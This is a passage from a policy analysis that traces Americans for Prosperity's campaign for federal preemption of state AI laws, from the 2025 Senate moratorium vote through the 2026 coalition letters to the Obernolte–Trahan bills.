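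The Senate nearly removed the moratorium without a recorded vote. Cruz offered Blackburn a voice vote, remarking that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Senators had just adopted an amendment on unemployment benefits that way, and they soon did the same with one on Medicaid. Blackburn insisted on a roll call, which made Republicans who had supported the moratorium choose publicly whether to keep it or remove it.

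Senators could vote to remove the moratorium and still support federal preemption in another form. Blackburn said that states should be free to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation", such as her Kids Online Safety Act. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepted that there was room to debate overriding a targeted set of state laws as part of a federal framework.

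The White House and Republican leaders in both chambers backed the moratorium before the deal collapsed, according to the Associated Press. Andrews counted four Republican senators, including Blackburn, who had vocally opposed it from the start of the Senate debate. Hawley was a known opponent, and Reason also listed Paul. NBC News' *'Big, beautiful bill' passes Senate without AI-law moratorium* added Jerry Moran of Kansas and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin.

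Cruz told the Senate that the compromise "would have passed easily", but the vote would probably have been closer than that. Republicans held 53 seats. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus had voted no, Cruz could have lost three Republicans and still won with Vance's tie-breaking vote. Hawley, Paul, Moran and Johnson could have defeated him by voting no together, even with Blackburn on his side. Some of them might have accepted a shorter pause with more exemptions. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media and opposed the deal, conceded that hours before the vote the moratorium had looked as if it might survive. Most of the other Republicans had not objected in public, and a large majority of them would probably have voted for the five-year pause on Monday afternoon if Blackburn had stood by it.

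## How Americans for Prosperity responded to the defeat

AFP treated the budget bill as a victory even though the moratorium was gone. In *AFP Lauds Passage of Tax Package through U.S. Senate*, issued the day the bill passed, chief government affairs officer Brent Gardner thanked Thune and "all the committee chairs," who included Cruz, for making the 2017 tax cuts permanent. When Trump signed the bill, Seidel called it a "monumental victory" in *AFP to President Trump*. The group then bought advertisements to promote the law. The first would cover tax cuts, border security, energy costs and Medicaid, according to *AFP Launches National Ad and Grassroots Campaign to Spotlight the Real Benefits*.

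AFP does not appear to have issued a statement on the 99–1 vote itself. Until the House voted on July 3, complaining about the moratorium's removal could have put the tax cuts at risk, but AFP no longer had that reason to keep quiet afterwards.

Some of its allies took the loss much harder. Alliance for the Future's *After Reconciliation* called it "a serious loss for American innovation" and insisted that the proposed language had already protected child welfare rules, the issue over which Blackburn had abandoned the compromise. James Erwin of Digital Liberty, a technology policy group tied to Americans for Tax Reform, considered the moratorium the bill's "biggest missed opportunity". In *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, he wanted Congress to try again in the next reconciliation bill, which House Speaker Mike Johnson had promised for the fall. He also warned that Democrats could win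 the 2026 midterm elections "and with them the argument".

AFP next took a public position on AI in late July, when the White House released its AI Action Plan. The plan told federal agencies to keep AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, a milder version of Cruz's broadband condition. Gardner said the plan would "ensure America leads the world" in a statement posted on the White House website, DeSmog reported. Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI* (2025), which probably concerns the same plan, asked Congress to "codify these efforts" and remove permitting barriers to AI infrastructure.

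### The SANDBOX Act and the October filing

In September 2025 Cruz published a legislative framework for AI and a bill, the SANDBOX Act, that would let companies apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for temporary waivers from federal regulations that hold back their AI products. Applicants would have to explain how they planned to manage the risks. The waivers would last two years and could be renewed.

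The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz’s AI Framework* includes 25 names, among them AFP, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. The Act would have left state laws alone, although Cruz's framework also called for federal standards to prevent a patchwork of state laws.

On October 27, AFP policy analyst Mario Ottero replied to OSTP, which had asked the public which federal regulations were hindering AI. He used part of his short reply to criticize state regulations again. The filing called for a "temporary federal moratorium on new AI-related regulations" until the country had a consistent national framework (Americans for Prosperity, 2025).

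The word "new" made this request narrower than the 2025 moratorium, which would also have stopped states from enforcing existing AI laws. But Ottero's pause could have lasted longer, because it would have ended only when a national framework existed, while the House version of the moratorium would have expired after ten years. There was a real possibility that Congress would never agree on a framework, since it had already spent years failing to pass a privacy law.

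Ottero also wrote that a moratorium "would not infringe upon state authority". That is hard to accept, because preventing a state from adopting a rule reduces its authority. His better argument, which the Chamber also made, was that without federal action California could set the rules for everyone else.

### The defense bill and the executive order

Three weeks later, Republicans in Congress tried again. House leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). Congress passes this defense bill every year, so lawmakers often try to attach provisions that might not pass on their own. Trump supported the effort, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market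 legal group. Congress left preemption out of the bill after state legislators and attorneys general objected.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would lose access to BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money a state has left after paying for its networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Cruz had spent June assuring senators that his AI condition would not affect the older broadband money, but Trump's order attached an AI condition to part of that money.

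An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, made that objection within days. AFP's allies accepted the limit too. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *After AI Executive Order, Taxpayer Watchdog Calls for Congressionally Enacted National AI* (2025) welcomed the order but noted that the responsibility "ultimately falls on Congress". AFP addressed its next two letters to Congress.

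### The letter of January 28, 2026

AFP organized the first of them, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), and Gardner is listed first among its 43 signatories. They asked Congress for "a targeted federal approach" that would temporarily preempt "certain" state laws specific to AI.

Most of the reasons had appeared in AFP's June 2025 statement, which warned that a patchwork would "crush startups". The signers added the argument that companies pass compliance costs on to consumers as higher prices, but did not estimate how much prices would rise.

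The signers now used the word "targeted", but they didn't specify which state laws or categories of laws Congress should preempt, or for how many years. A reader could take "certain" to mean a few statutes on the most advanced models or nearly everything the House version had covered. This vagueness probably made it easier to gather 43 signatures.

The signers answered the charge that they wanted no rules at all. They wrote that "existing laws and federal agencies" would continue to apply while Congress developed a "thoughtful, balanced national framework". Thierer had told House members much the same in May 2025. The promise of a national framework was firmer this time, but Congress would still suspend state laws first and decide later what should replace them.

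Alliance for the Future described the proposal as a "short term pause on certain state specific regimes" when explaining why it had signed. At least one of the groups asking for "temporary preemption" therefore understood it as a moratorium.

Several of AFP's allies from June 2025 signed, including Americans for Tax Reform, NetChoice, the Abundance Institute and R Street, for which Thierer signed. James Czerniawski, who co-wrote AFP's original March 2025 request for a moratorium, signed for his new employer, the Consumer Choice Center. Eleven signatories were state-level think tanks, such as Arizona's Goldwater Institute. Their support gave the coalition a partial answer to the charge that it was overriding the states.

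The Chamber, the NVCA, TechNet, Club for Growth, the American Innovators Network, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz did not sign the letter. They may still have been interested, since several of them had backed Cruz's framework a few months earlier and AFP may not have asked them to sign. Technology companies were represented by their trade associations, including NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association. After the Senate vote, Michael Petricone of the Consumer Technology Association had complained of "an impossible environment for innovation", according to an Axios report reprinted on the Economic Security Project's *In the Media* page.

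### The letter of March 24, 2026

On March 20 the White House published recommendations for a national AI law. They covered seven areas, including child protection, free speech, workforce development and the preemption of certain state AI laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Some of the recommendations were an unusual fit for a free-market coalition, such as the grants and tax incentives to help small businesses use AI in the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

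Four days later AFP and 31 other signatories urged Congress to adopt the framework, in a letter that the conservative group Independent Women (2026) published. The signers wrote of "a consistent national standard for AI development" and avoided the word "preempt". They also credited the framework with recognizing "an important role for the states" in enforcing laws on child protection, fraud and consumer protection.

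Twenty-eight of the January signatories also signed the March letter, and fifteen did not. R Street, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Computer & Communications Industry Association all dropped out, as did five of the eleven state think tanks. The March letter contains far more praise for Trump, which may have put some of them off, but that is a guess.

AFP's requests had changed considerably in nine months:

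| Document | What it would stop | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 statement | State AI laws covered by Cruz's moratorium | After ten years |
| October 2025 filing | "New AI-related regulations" | When a national framework exists |
| January 2026 letter | "Certain" state AI laws, unnamed | After a limited period, length unstated |
| March 2026 letter | State laws that conflict with a national standard | No end date |

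The largest change, shown in the last row, is that AFP had stopped asking for a pause and was asking for a lasting federal law. This addressed the earlier complaint that AFP wanted to remove state rules without replacing them, but it also meant that states could permanently lose their power over some AI questions. The January signers had specifically promised to avoid "locking in a permanent regulatory outcome".

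The role offered to the states was a smaller concession than it sounded, because even the House version had left ordinary fraud statutes in place. The March signers didn't answer the harder question of whether a state could keep a law written specifically for AI, such as a rule on what chatbots may say to children.

Opponents saw the framework as another gift to the industry. MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws* quoted Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation calling it "Mad Max for the AI industry". The framework also included a federal sandbox that would exempt AI companies from some federal regulations, much as Cruz's bill would have.

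### The Great American AI Act

The first bipartisan attempt came on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would, for three years, preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but leave states free to regulate how people and companies use AI.

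The patchwork argument had always been most convincing for laws on how companies build models, and the draft mostly kept to those. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. It would also "federalize" the safety laws that California, New York and Illinois had passed for the most advanced models.

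Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have replaced state rules with federal ones. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risks, defined in the draft as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have cost up to $1 million a day.

The draft still met much of the same opposition. Over 200 state lawmakers from 42 states urged Congress to oppose its preemption clause (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*). On June 18, more than 130 groups signed a letter against it, organized by the progressive group Demand Progress (*130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). In *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (Demand Progress, 2026), the signatories called the ban on state regulation the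 heart of the proposal and said "the rest is wrapping". They also wrote that "Industry has tried this before, and lost," citing the 99–1 vote and the failed attempt in the defense bill.

That criticism fits AFP's January letter better than it fits the draft. The January signers asked Congress to suspend state laws and offered only the prospect of a framework, the same arrangement the Senate had rejected. The Obernolte–Trahan draft contained actual duties and penalties, so opponents could reasonably call it too weak but not empty. The groups' second argument does apply to the draft. Their letter, as posted by Check My Ads, one of the groups behind it, asked Congress to "set a strong federal floor" and let the states build on it. The draft's three-year ceiling would have frozen state law on AI development while the technology was changing quickly.

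AFP does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft, even though the draft offered roughly what the January letter had requested, a temporary preemption of some state AI laws. But the draft also contained federal safety duties resembling those in SB 1047, the California bill AFP had attacked in 2025. Taking a position would have meant either accepting a kind of regulation AFP disliked or rejecting the most serious preemption bill yet. The group may also have been focused on other issues. DeSmog reported that by late 2025 AFP had made faster permits for energy projects and data centers one of its main political priorities.

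### Where preemption stood in late 2026

Obernolte and Trahan responded to the criticism by introducing a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and the reporting of safety incidents. States would keep their generally applicable laws, their laws protecting minors and their rules for businesses that use AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation called the bill an improvement but objected to the preemption and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. AFP seems to have been silent on this bill as well.

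Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. As of November 29, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules, and the administration was relying on executive action. In July, the Federal Trade Commission had proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override a state AI law like Colorado's wherever the state law conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission had no such power.

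The states had meanwhile kept legislating. Illinois passed its law on advanced models shortly before the Obernolte–Trahan draft came out, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. Colorado, which AFP had used as a warning in its first request for a moratorium, loosened its AI law without any act of Congress. In May 2026 Polis signed a replacement for the 2024 law that relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Federal pressure may have helped. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the old law, though no court had ruled.

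Erwin's warning about the midterms also came true, at least in the House, where Democrats will have the majority from January 2027. Broadband Breakfast reported that on November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let a state keep any law more protective than the federal one. California could then keep setting stricter standards than its neighbors, and developers would still have to follow them. This would preserve much of the patchwork of state laws that AFP had spent more than a year asking Congress to remove.
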